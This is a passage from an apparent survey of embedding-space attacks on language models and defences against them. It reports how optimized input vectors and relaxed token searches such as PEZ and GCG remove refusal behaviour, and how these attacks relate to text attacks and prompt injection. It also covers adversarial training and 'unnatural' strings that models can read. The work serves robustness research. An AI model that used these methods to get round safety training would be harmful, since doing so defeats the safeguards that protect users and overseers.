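| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | 128 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | not tested |
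| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | not tested | not tested | 512 |

Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have vectors with the same number of dimensions, but a Llama vector holds three times as much book text and twice as many random words. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of a model's training. Dimension seems to limit how much text a vector can hold, and training seems to determine how close a model comes to that limit. If so, better-trained models are easier to control through their embeddings, which does not follow from the dimension theory alone.

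In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector, but only 792 tokens of random words. In both cases, the vector removed about the same amount of the model's uncertainty about the text. Predictable text uses less of a vector's capacity because the model can predict much of it without the vector. For a jailbreak, the relevant measure of output size is therefore probably how unlikely the wanted answer is under the model, not the number of possible continuations, 50,000^t. An opening that agrees to help is short and common in training text, so it should need very little of one vector's capacity.

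### What the scaling law leaves out

A compression experiment and an attack produce the same law, which raises doubt about how much the law explains. An input cannot determine more bits of output than it contains, so the amount of output an attacker can control has a ceiling proportional to the number of attacked positions, whether the model is robust or fragile. Fort's measurements go beyond this counting argument by showing that a short gradient search gets within a factor of 15 to 50 of the ceiling, and does so consistently as the dimensions change.

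The image theory makes a stronger claim, that nearly every ordinary input lies close to one with a different output. Fort's experiments could not test this, because the attacker could add vectors of any size. In the main experiments the attacker also controlled every position in the context, so no part of the original input had to stay the same. Fort leaves size-limited changes to later work. The use of random targets may be a smaller limitation, since Fort's first trials with natural text gave similar results. But the experiments used base models with at most 2.8 billion parameters and no refusal training, so the results can't show how hard it is to overturn a refusal.

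*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. The attack makes small changes to the embeddings of the harmful request itself, and was tested on four chat models. Every altered vector stayed closer to its own token than to any other, so converting the vectors back to text returned the original request exactly. The altered requests still drew out harmful answers more often than GCG and two other attacks did, and most of the answers stayed on topic. This is the closest equivalent in text to the panda image that a classifier labelled a gibbon after a small change to its pixels. But the limit on the changes is looser than in images, because neighbouring tokens can lie far apart in embedding space, and a vector can move a long way while still being nearest to its original token.

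### Removing refusals with a few vectors

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) uses embedding-space attacks against refusal training. The method repeats the gradient step from the image attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with no limit on the total change. It aims to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Llama-2-7B-Chat did so for every request in a standard set of harmful requests, after an average of 8.8 passes through the network.

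When the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps instead of jumping to another token, a handful of steps is enough, as the linear theory would predict. GCG can take hundreds of steps on the same model, each with many passes. This contrast helps explain why the gradient ranks single token swaps so poorly. It suggests that the linear theory fails for these swaps because they are large, not because language models are unusually curved everywhere.

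The follow-up study, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), left the request intact and placed the adversarial vectors after it. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests for every model, except for 99.4% on Vicuna with a single vector, if success on any attempt during the optimization counts. When only the first attempt that produced the agreeing opening was counted, the rate was as low as 68.5% on Llama-2. Some of these successes may not be real, since the researchers detected refusals by looking for set phrases such as an apology, but a separate classifier did rate the answers as more toxic for most models.

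Schwinn and colleagues also trained a single set of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. By the more generous count, it worked on nearly all of them, so it seems to have switched off refusal in general. It worked at least as often as fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and took less computation.

The number of vectors mattered less than one might expect from the dimension theory. When the researchers attacked each request separately, more vectors helped on Llama-2 but made little difference on the other models. When they used one set of vectors for all requests, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors rose. A single vector already has far more capacity than is needed to make the model start its answer by agreeing, so additional dimensions may mostly give the optimization more room to overfit. Consistent with this, later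 steps of the search were less successful than earlier ones.

### Why rounding to the nearest tokens undoes the attack

A user of an ordinary chatbot can't enter vectors. Replacing each optimized vector with the token whose embedding is nearest usually destroys the effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined why in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They had trained a single vector that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answer on all 50 mathematics problems in their first test. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the loss returned to about its level before training.

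Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the vector was fragile. They trained two such vectors independently and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could tolerate a small displacement. After rounding, the loss was high everywhere along the line, including at the ends. The researchers conclude that rounding moves a vector further than it can tolerate.

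They then tried to increase the tolerance by adding random noise to the vector throughout training. Training still succeeded with noise about ten times the typical spread of values in the model's own embeddings, but the resulting vectors still failed after rounding. The linear theory provides a plausible explanation. The effects of random changes to thousands of coordinates largely cancel out, while the effects of changes aligned with the gradient add up. Rounding removes the displacement that the optimization built up, so the changes it makes are not random.

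Rounding at regular intervals during training didn't help either. The loss jumped each time, recovered, and jumped just as far the next time. Using other measures of distance, reducing the number of dimensions before rounding, and using ten vectors instead of one didn't help either. The researchers gave up on finding suitable tokens and wrote the vector into the model's embedding table, which requires control of the model.

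### Relaxing the tokens

Other researchers have made converting vectors back to tokens part of the search. GCG represents a choice of token as a list of ones and zeros. One approach relaxes this by allowing fractions that add up to 1, so that the model receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings. The search can then follow the gradient smoothly, while repeated corrections push the weights towards a single token. PEZ instead computes each gradient at the nearest valid tokens but applies the change to the unrounded vectors, which accumulate small changes until a different token becomes the nearest.

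*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that pulls every vector towards the average token embedding. Most tokens lie close to that average, so vectors held near it move less when rounded to tokens. Every method ran for 250 steps, and an attack counted as successful only if two automated judges both found the answer harmful. The penalized search succeeded on 38% of requests on Llama-2 and 63% on Vicuna, compared with 13.5% and 25.5% for GCG, 8.5% and 29.5% for a relaxed mixture, and 6% and 19% for the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues with its vectors rounded to tokens at the end.

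The penalty explains only part of this improvement. Without it, the search by Chacko and colleagues still reached 33% on Llama-2, far above the 6% for the older attack, so the gain there must have come mainly from other changes to the optimization. On Vicuna, removing the penalty cut the rate to 19.5%, about the same as for the older attack, so the penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain. Distance from the tokens is evidently a more serious obstacle on some models than on others.

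Even the best of these rates is well below the near-total success of unrounded vectors. This may be because few typed inputs have the same effect, or because relaxed searches miss most of those that do. The failures of early token searches are a reason to be cautious about the first explanation.

### What a successful embedding attack is evidence of

Embedding attacks can test whether a model retains information it was trained to remove. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to remove information about the Harry Potter books, and recovered significantly more of it than direct questions did. But an optimized vector can itself supply the information that appears in the output. In the compression experiments, a single vector could make a model produce hundreds of random words that it had not learned beforehand. Schwinn and colleagues guarded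 against this by optimizing only for the opening of a response, which didn't contain the answer. The vectors that worked on unseen harmful requests also could not have contained the answers, because those requests weren't used to train them.

Researchers also use embedding attacks as a worst case for text attacks. Every typed prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so if no sequence of n vectors can break a model, no prompt of n tokens can either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) treats embedding attacks as an upper bound in this sense. In practice, the bound holds only if the optimization finds a working sequence of vectors whenever one exists. A successful embedding attack also doesn't imply that any text attack would succeed.

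Easley and Farquhar compared the two kinds of attack on five versions of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. Two versions use Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, which trains the model to represent a harmful request as it would a harmless or refused one. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence, push the model's internal response to harmful requests away from its original form. The text attack, PEZ, could choose 60 tokens freely and make up to ten attempts per request.

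| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Success of embedding attack | Success of PEZ (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Trained to make harmful answers less probable | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| LIRA with an added adversarial stage | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Both attacks rank the five versions in the same order. But the embedding attack's success rates on the first three are almost the same, while PEZ succeeds more than twice as often on the released model as on the one with circuit breakers. An attack that almost always succeeds can't show which of two models is harder to break with text. PEZ's low success rates are also uncertain, because a stronger token search might succeed more often.

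The same experiments are also relevant to the dimension theory, because Easley and Farquhar varied the share of each embedding that the attacker could change. When the attacker controlled every dimension, the strongest LIRA version still blocked more attacks than the released model or the earlier defences did when the attacker controlled only one dimension in 32. Training therefore made more difference here than a 32-fold change in the number of dimensions the attacker controlled. Fort had assumed that χ was the same across models but expected adversarial training to change it.

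### How well embedding attacks predict text attacks

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They attacked 33 open models with six text attacks, trying 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as successful if any prompt worked. This took about 29 minutes per request on one high-end processor, whereas an embedding attack took about 5 seconds. They then checked whether three faster tests could predict the results: an embedding attack, prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer for it), and making the request without an attack.

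Direct requests, the simplest test, ranked models best. Across model families, their rank correlation with the full set of text attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. But models that resist attack refuse nearly all direct requests, so telling them apart takes enough requests to catch the rare failures. With fewer than 50 requests, embedding attacks ranked models better. They also gave a better linear prediction of the actual success rate.

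These correlations are useful to a developer who has to choose between versions of a model and can't run the full set of attacks. They are weaker evidence that embedding attacks and text attacks exploit the same weakness, because a direct request, which exploits no adversarial direction, predicts the ranking at least as well. Perhaps all the tests mainly measure how thoroughly a model has learned to refuse. Several of the 33 models are also copies of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for different lengths of time, so they are not independent cases, and nearly all the models are small.

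*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks through typed input with attacks that tamper with a model's activations or weights, and found no clear correlation between their success rates at jailbreaking. Fine-tuning attacks succeeded more often than the best of five typed attacks on each model, so they could still serve as a cautious estimate of the worst that typed input might do. On average, the best predictors of a typed attack's success were other typed attacks.

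### Whether anyone can reach those vectors

The most direct objection to this evidence is that no typed input corresponds to these vectors. Beyer and colleagues themselves call embedding attacks impractical against real systems, most of which accept only text. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that vectors made for one model do not work on another, because each model has its own embedding space. The small changes found by Li and colleagues strengthen the objection, because converting the changed vectors back to text gives the original request, which the model can refuse as usual.

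The objection is weaker for systems that accept more than text. Fort's examples are models that read images and retrieval systems that feed stored documents to the model as vectors. An attacker who controls the image or document has some influence over those vectors, but only within what the encoder can produce. The image attacks on MiniGPT-4 worked this way.

Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can enter whatever vectors they like. The same person can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, so embedding attacks mainly save them computation rather than give them a new ability. Some developers also use these attacks in training because they can produce many attacked examples with little computation.

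## Training against perturbed embeddings and the data it takes

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it the right answer to each attacked input. For chat models this takes a lot of computation, because GCG can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find one suffix. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead. By their count, an attacked example took about 1/128 of the computation it took in R2D2, an earlier method built on GCG, and a whole training run took 1/299. Researchers had already trained BERT, an older model for analysing text, against perturbed embeddings, largely to improve its ordinary accuracy. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to know whether such training would make a chat model resist attacks made of text.

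Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer h and a refusal s. Let e stand for the request's embeddings. An inner step looks for the shift δ that makes the harmful answer most probable, with the shift at each position no longer than ε:

δ* = argmax log p(h | e + δ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε at every position i

An outer step then changes the model's weights so as to minimize the average, over all examples, of

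log p(h | e + δ*) − log p(s | e + δ*)

This makes the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable under the worst shift the inner step found. Another term rewards normal answers to ordinary requests, since without it the model may learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten gradient steps to find the shift and set ε to 5–10% of the average length of a token embedding.

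It isn't obvious why this should help against text attacks. The shifted vectors match no token, and ε is so small that rounding most of them to the nearest token would probably recover the original request. A GCG suffix leaves the request's embeddings unchanged and adds new tokens at positions that training never perturbed.

Yet training on perturbed embeddings does help against text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tested six such attacks on six open chat models. Four of the attacks search for a suffix, and the other two, PAIR and DeepInception, rewrite the request in fluent language. The training lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of attack and model. On Vicuna-7B, for example, GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% and PAIR's from 64.4% to 7.8%.

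### A linear model of why it works

Fu and Wang's explanation comes from the theory of in-context learning. They replace the chat model with a single layer of simplified attention, and the conversation with a regression problem. Each prompt contains N worked examples, each pairing an input x with a number y = w·x. The vector w is hidden and differs from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict y for one new x. An embedding matrix W first converts every x into a vector, much as a language model's embedding table does for tokens.

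During training, the attacker may shift each embedded example by up to ε. At test time the attacker has no access to the embeddings and instead shifts the last M raw inputs, by up to ρ each, in imitation of an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under this second attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs along different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so for a given W, training against larger shifts in embedding space lowers the bound on the error that an attack in input space can cause. The fourth powers make the reduction depend strongly on the radius. If σ_min is 1, a radius of 0.5 reduces the first term by 6% and a radius of 2 reduces it by 94%.

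The formula for the trained model shows that training against shifts has the same effect as ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's coefficients towards zero. The model gives less weight to all the examples in its prompt, so examples that an attacker has altered do less damage, but unaltered examples also have less influence. If ε grows without limit while W stays the same, the prediction goes to zero whatever the prompt contains, and only the constant error remains. A chatbot that refuses too much might be the closest equivalent.

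Two features of the proof weaken its conclusion. First, training also changes W, so the singular values need not stay the same when ε changes. Second, the result is an upper limit on the error of a model trained on a simplified loss, so reducing that limit does not guarantee a lower error.

### What the six-model test supports

The bound also implies that an embedding matrix should have singular values of similar size, since large ones increase the sum and a very small one reduces the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values and compared training with and without it. They measured the quality of ordinary answers by how often an automated judge rated them above an older OpenAI model's answers.

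| Model | Average success of six attacks: original / perturbed embeddings / with penalty | Answers preferred: original / perturbed embeddings / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 7.6% / 10.9% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 4.9% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 12.4% / 5.7% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 2.1% / 2.5% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
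| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 12.5% / 9.0% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

Training on perturbed embeddings does protect models from attacks, but it also worsens their ordinary answers. After this training, Mistral-7B had the second-lowest attack success and by far the worst ordinary answers. Some of its resistance may come from lost ability, because a model that rarely answers well will also rarely give a useful harmful answer.

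The evidence on singular values is weak. With the penalty, Llama-2 resisted attacks better with almost no further loss of answer quality, and Vicuna gave much better answers with slightly less resistance. On Llama-3.1, the penalty made the answers worse and did not improve resistance. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of training only a fifth as much weight in the runs with the penalty, and that change alone could preserve answer quality. When they varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, neither resistance nor answer quality changed in a consistent direction. They suspect that the optimizer cancelled out the differences.

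More importantly for the theory, every run used the same radius, ε = 0.05, so the experiments do not test the bound's main prediction, that a larger radius protects better. They do confirm that training on perturbed embeddings protects against text attacks, which Xhonneux and colleagues had already found.

### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

An earlier proof uses almost the same regression model to ask how long the training attacks need to be. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, left out the embedding matrix and let the attacker append M extra examples with shifted inputs, both in training and at test time. The part of their error bound that depends on these two lengths is

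N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

To keep this term constant as attacks get longer, the training length has to grow only as the square root of the attack length. Suppose a defender trains against suffixes of length 10 and faces attacks of length 30. Leaving out N², the term is 30²/10⁴ = 0.09. If the attacks become four times as long, at length 120, the term rises sixteenfold to 1.44. Doubling the training length to 20 brings it back to 120²/20⁴ = 0.09.

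The reason is again that training shrinks the model's reliance on its prompt. With M_train altered examples, that reliance shrinks by a factor that grows roughly as M_train². Because the error is squared, the damage from an attack falls as M_train⁴, while a longer attack increases the damage only as M_test². The result gives a rate of growth but not the constants, so it does not establish that training against 11 tokens is enough for an attack of 120 tokens, although 11 is about the square root of 120.

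Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train on all five, with correlations above 0.7. This only weakly supports the square root, because any measure that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would probably correlate too. The practical result is more convincing. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment and took 12 to 14 hours, compared with about 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes.

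The pattern held less well for searches that the training had not used. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. Results also differed between DeepInception and PAIR, which rewrite the request instead of adding a suffix. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded 76% of the time before training, 39% after training on 5-token suffixes and never after training on 20-token ones. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% with 20-token suffixes but was 55% with 50-token ones, so longer training suffixes did not reliably help against it.

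### The distance between these proofs and a chat model

Both proofs concern a single layer of linear attention. Real models stack dozens of attention layers, and each includes a nonlinear step, softmax, that lets the layer put most of its weight on a few tokens. The proofs also assume that inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, but the words of a request depend heavily on one another. An attacker in the proofs may shift an input in any direction within a ball, while a user can only choose from a fixed list of tokens. Fu and colleagues point out that if each token is written as a list of zeros with a single one, swapping any token for another shifts the input by a distance of √2. This makes the two kinds of attack comparable in size, though most points in the ball still match no token.

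The task also differs, because in regression every prompt has a correct numerical answer and any large error counts as a successful attack, whereas a jailbreak has to get a particular kind of answer from a model that could refuse. Regression has no equivalent of a harmful request, so the theory can't distinguish a model that has learned what to refuse from one that has become less sensitive to all of its input. That distinction matters in a chatbot, as the loss of answer quality in the six-model test suggests.

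### A case where perturbed embeddings added nothing

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *SecPO* that the method failed when they applied it to prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions. They started from the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, which uses fixed text templates to plant instructions in the training data. They added ten trainable vectors to each planted instruction and optimized the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model obey the instruction. They tried both step counts with three placements of the vectors, for a total of six configurations, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

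Attacks from a set of fixed templates succeeded on 98.1% of test cases before any training and on 1.8% after training on text alone. With the vectors added, they succeeded on between 2.2% and 7.0%. Ten steps always protected the model better than five, but they did more harm to its ordinary ability. In one placement, the extra steps reduced attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%.

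This is evidence against the method's general usefulness, but weaker evidence against the idea that protection carries over from embeddings to text. Every configuration included the text templates, which alone stopped nearly all the test attacks, so adding the vectors could improve little. Attacks that adapt to the model did far better than fixed ones, as in Nasr and colleagues' tests of the same defence. Three adaptive attacks succeeded 85% to 95% of the time against the version trained on text alone, but Chen and colleagues did not report adaptive attacks on the six configurations.

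They made much more progress by improving the training text. For each of about 19,000 training examples, they had another language model try 240 wordings of the planted instruction and kept the most effective one. With the loss function unchanged, the three adaptive attacks then succeeded 24% to 32% of the time. A new loss function reduced this to between 7% and 12%. The number of training examples was the same throughout.

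### Requests that the training data does not cover

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain such failures by distinguishing two averages. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss around each request, averaged over the training set. Developers care about the same worst-case loss averaged over all the requests that might lead to a harmful answer. A better inner step finds a worse shift around each training request, but it doesn't add requests that are missing from the set. Hu and colleagues give the example of a harmful request put into the past tense, which may lie far from anything in the training set.

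Their main test used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful answer, the model generates requests that could naturally have come before it. These "inpainting" attacks succeeded on 98% of requests to the original Llama-3-8B and on 88% after training on perturbed embeddings. The same training had reduced GCG's success rate from 39% to 4%. It had also reduced the success rate of Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, from 99% to zero. Hu and colleagues had limited the number of steps but not the size of the shifts, so a small ε doesn't obviously explain why the training failed to stop inpainting.

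They then generated new requests with the diffusion model and trained on perturbed versions of those. Inpainting success fell to 32%, and the share of requests on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded fell from 88% to 36%. Training on the new requests without perturbing their embeddings reduced inpainting success further, to 23%, but left Best-of-N's success rate at 88%. More varied requests and perturbed embeddings seem to protect against different attacks. The improvement against inpainting probably overstates how well the method would handle an unfamiliar attack, because the same technique produced the training requests and the test attack, although the harmful topics came from different collections.

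### Whether the number of examples is what matters

As one reason for the gap, Hu and colleagues cite the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning. The two in-context learning proofs do not show how many training problems the model needs, because both assume that it trains on the exact average over all possible regression problems, which amounts to unlimited data. The N in their bounds is the number of examples inside one prompt, and M is the length of an attack.

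Hu and colleagues came closest to measuring this on a chat model, by varying the number of generated requests for each harmful topic. Inpainting success on Llama-3-8B fell from 54% with one request per topic to 22% with sixteen, as the theory of scarce data predicts, while the model's willingness to answer harmless questions stayed about the same. But the choice of requests mattered at least as much as their number. With the sixteen least effective of 1,000 generated requests, inpainting still succeeded 61% of the time, so a single effective request protected the model better than sixteen poor ones. Schmidt's theorem can't explain this difference, because it assumes that every example comes from the same distribution and is equally informative.

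A developer can also make a model more resistant without collecting more data. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to the training examples on which the attacked model did worst. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 10.0% to 5.6%. With 40 test requests per attack, the difference is about seven successes out of 160, but the reductions were larger with another version of continuous training.

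The most systematic evidence on quantity comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into text classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. GCG attacks on film reviews succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which makes size necessary but not sufficient for a flat function.

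Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, adding 200 newly attacked texts to a growing pool in each round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts was already high on most tasks and usually stayed the same or improved slightly, so resistance kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, as the theory of scarce data predicts. Resistance to BEAST, an attack not used in the training, also rose.

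Other results from Howe and colleagues fit that theory less well. When the attacker put the adversarial tokens near the end of the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their resistance. No model kept most of its resistance when the tokens came at the beginning, and more training on suffixes did not reliably help. Larger models also needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, although each round took more computation. If embedding width corresponds to the dimension d in Schmidt's theorem, larger models should have needed more examples, because their embeddings are wider. Embedding width may be the wrong dimension, since the attacker could choose only ten tokens whatever the size of the model. Or larger models may start with better representations of the text, which could outweigh any effect of width.

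Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. Each time the defender doubled the computation spent on training, an attacker could hold GCG's success rate on spam at 2% by less than doubling the computation spent on each text. This was true of every model size they tested, but larger models took more computation to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the advantage could eventually pass to the defender. They trained only against token searches, and they note that attacks on a model's internal vectors, which take less computation, might change the balance.

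A direct test of sample complexity in a chat model would vary the number of distinct attacked requests over several orders of magnitude, while holding constant the number of training updates, the radius ε and the effectiveness of the attacks, which Hu and colleagues found can matter more than quantity. It would measure resistance to kinds of attack absent from the training, using a search strong enough to find them, and count refusals of harmless requests. A second series without attacks would show how many examples ordinary refusal takes, because Schmidt's theorem is about the ratio of examples needed with attacks to examples needed without them. If embedding width is the right dimension, that ratio should be about four times as large at a width of 8,192 as at 512. The models would need to differ in width but as little as possible in overall ability. The Pythia and Qwen2.5 families are unsuitable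 because their larger models are also better at predicting text.

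## Unreadable strings that models can read

Some strings that look like nonsense to people affect language models in predictable ways, and several researchers take this as support for the theory of non-robust features. But the strongest evidence for the theory in images came from an unusual training experiment, which studies of text have only partly reproduced.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

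Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled photographs in the ordinary way. For each photograph, they chose a new class, altered the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but now carry the label "frog". They then trained a new classifier on only the altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

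With new classes chosen at random, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. A second version used a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every picture of a dog was labelled as a frog. A classifier that relied on what people can see would then do worse than guessing on the test photographs, but this one reached 43.7%. Only the adversarial change fitted the new label, so it must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class.

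Other researchers questioned how much of the accuracy was due to non-robust features. In the random version, the altered pictures can contain some visible features of the new class, and Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to them. The fixed-rule version is harder to explain this way, because the visible features mostly favour the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a classifier on unaltered pictures that another, briefly trained classifier had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels. The new classifier reached 49.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In his view, a trained classifier's labels carry information about that classifier, so the new one partly copies the old.

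Ilyas and colleagues replied that copying would not help on ordinary photographs unless the copied features were useful there. The adversarial pictures that Nakkiran (2019) constructed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* do not transfer between models, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. Both kinds of adversarial picture seem to occur in practice. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and checked whether attacks on one network also affected four others trained the same way. Many of the smallest successful changes hardly affected the other networks, while most of the larger changes did affect them. When attacks were designed not to transfer, random crops, flips and colour shifts restored the right answer about 86% of the time.

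*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection. Li and colleagues used four methods to train networks on pictures built to contain only non-robust features. One method used labels, while the other three worked without them, by matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept only 31% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary pictures, compared with 79% for pictures built from robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that help within one training method. This objection may matter less for chat models, because nearly all of them learn by predicting the next token and so could share the same shortcuts.

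### Strings that translate back into sentences

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for similar hidden information in text. They searched for "unnatural" versions of ordinary sentences, meaning strings that people find unreadable but that a model can turn back into the original. Let S be the sentence, x a candidate string and t an instruction, such as to translate x into natural language. The search looks for the x that maximizes

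Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

This is the log-probability of the original sentence, summed over several models M and instructions t. The search starts with the words of S in random order, inserts special characters, and then swaps tokens one at a time, as GCG does. Duan and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B.

One sentence used by Duan and colleagues describes a girl who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The unnatural version contains the numbers 7, 5 and 14 and the words "collected", "seastar" and "arms", mixed with fragments of code and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner". Duan and colleagues checked the strings by having them translated, and the translation matched the original exactly for 56% of one set and 66% of another.

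The strings then served as background for questions in plain English. One set of 100 contexts stated facts about invented companies and people, so a model could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 easy arithmetic problems. The comparison text was the starting point of the search, with the words shuffled and symbols inserted but no tokens optimized.

| Context | Invented facts: two models used in the search | Invented facts: five other models | Arithmetic: two models used in the search | Arithmetic: five other models |
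|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled, with symbols | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Unnatural | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

For the five other models, which included GPT-4o, shuffling lowered accuracy on invented facts by 0.44, and the search recovered 0.26 of that. On arithmetic, shuffling lowered accuracy by 0.61, and the search recovered 0.27. The search therefore added something useful that the shuffled words lacked, and the addition helped models not used in the search. This is the study's best evidence for shared hidden patterns.

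But much of the information was still readable in the strings. Models answered more than half of the questions about invented facts when given shuffled text, and the scoring for that set only checked whether the answer contained certain keywords, many of which may have been in the string. Duan and colleagues also measured how much the model's final activation changed when they deleted each token. Deleting tokens from the original sentence generally changed it most. When they barred those tokens from the search, the strings it found worked much less well.

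Recognizable words cannot be the whole explanation, because the shuffled text had them too. Duan and colleagues found that the activations for an unnatural context became more like those for the original as the model processed the question. They suggest that the model gives little weight to the noise and uses the question to infer how the remaining words fit together. The optimized tokens might make this easier by marking which words belong together, but the experiments do not isolate their effect.

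Duan and colleagues also tested the original arithmetic problems with only the most influential tokens kept. With 70% of the tokens kept, Llama-3-70B scored 0.24, compared with 0.75 on the unnatural versions. This gap is weak evidence about hidden patterns, because the deletion can remove numbers that the problem needs, such as the 14 in the starfish example.

### How much the unreadable instructions taught

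In the nearest parallel to the image experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models on unnatural text. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully prepared answers, and shortened the instructions so that the search could handle them. They replaced each instruction with an unnatural version, left the answers readable, and trained three base models on these pairs. An AI judge compared these models' answers with those of the same base models trained on the readable short instructions. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, where 50% means equal quality.

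The models might have learned to write good answers just from seeing the answers, so this result alone does not show that they learned anything from the unnatural instructions. To test this, Duan and colleagues trained other copies with each instruction replaced by random tokens or left empty. These copies did much worse in the judged comparisons, though the gap was often smaller on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

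| Base model | Readable instructions | Unnatural | Empty | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

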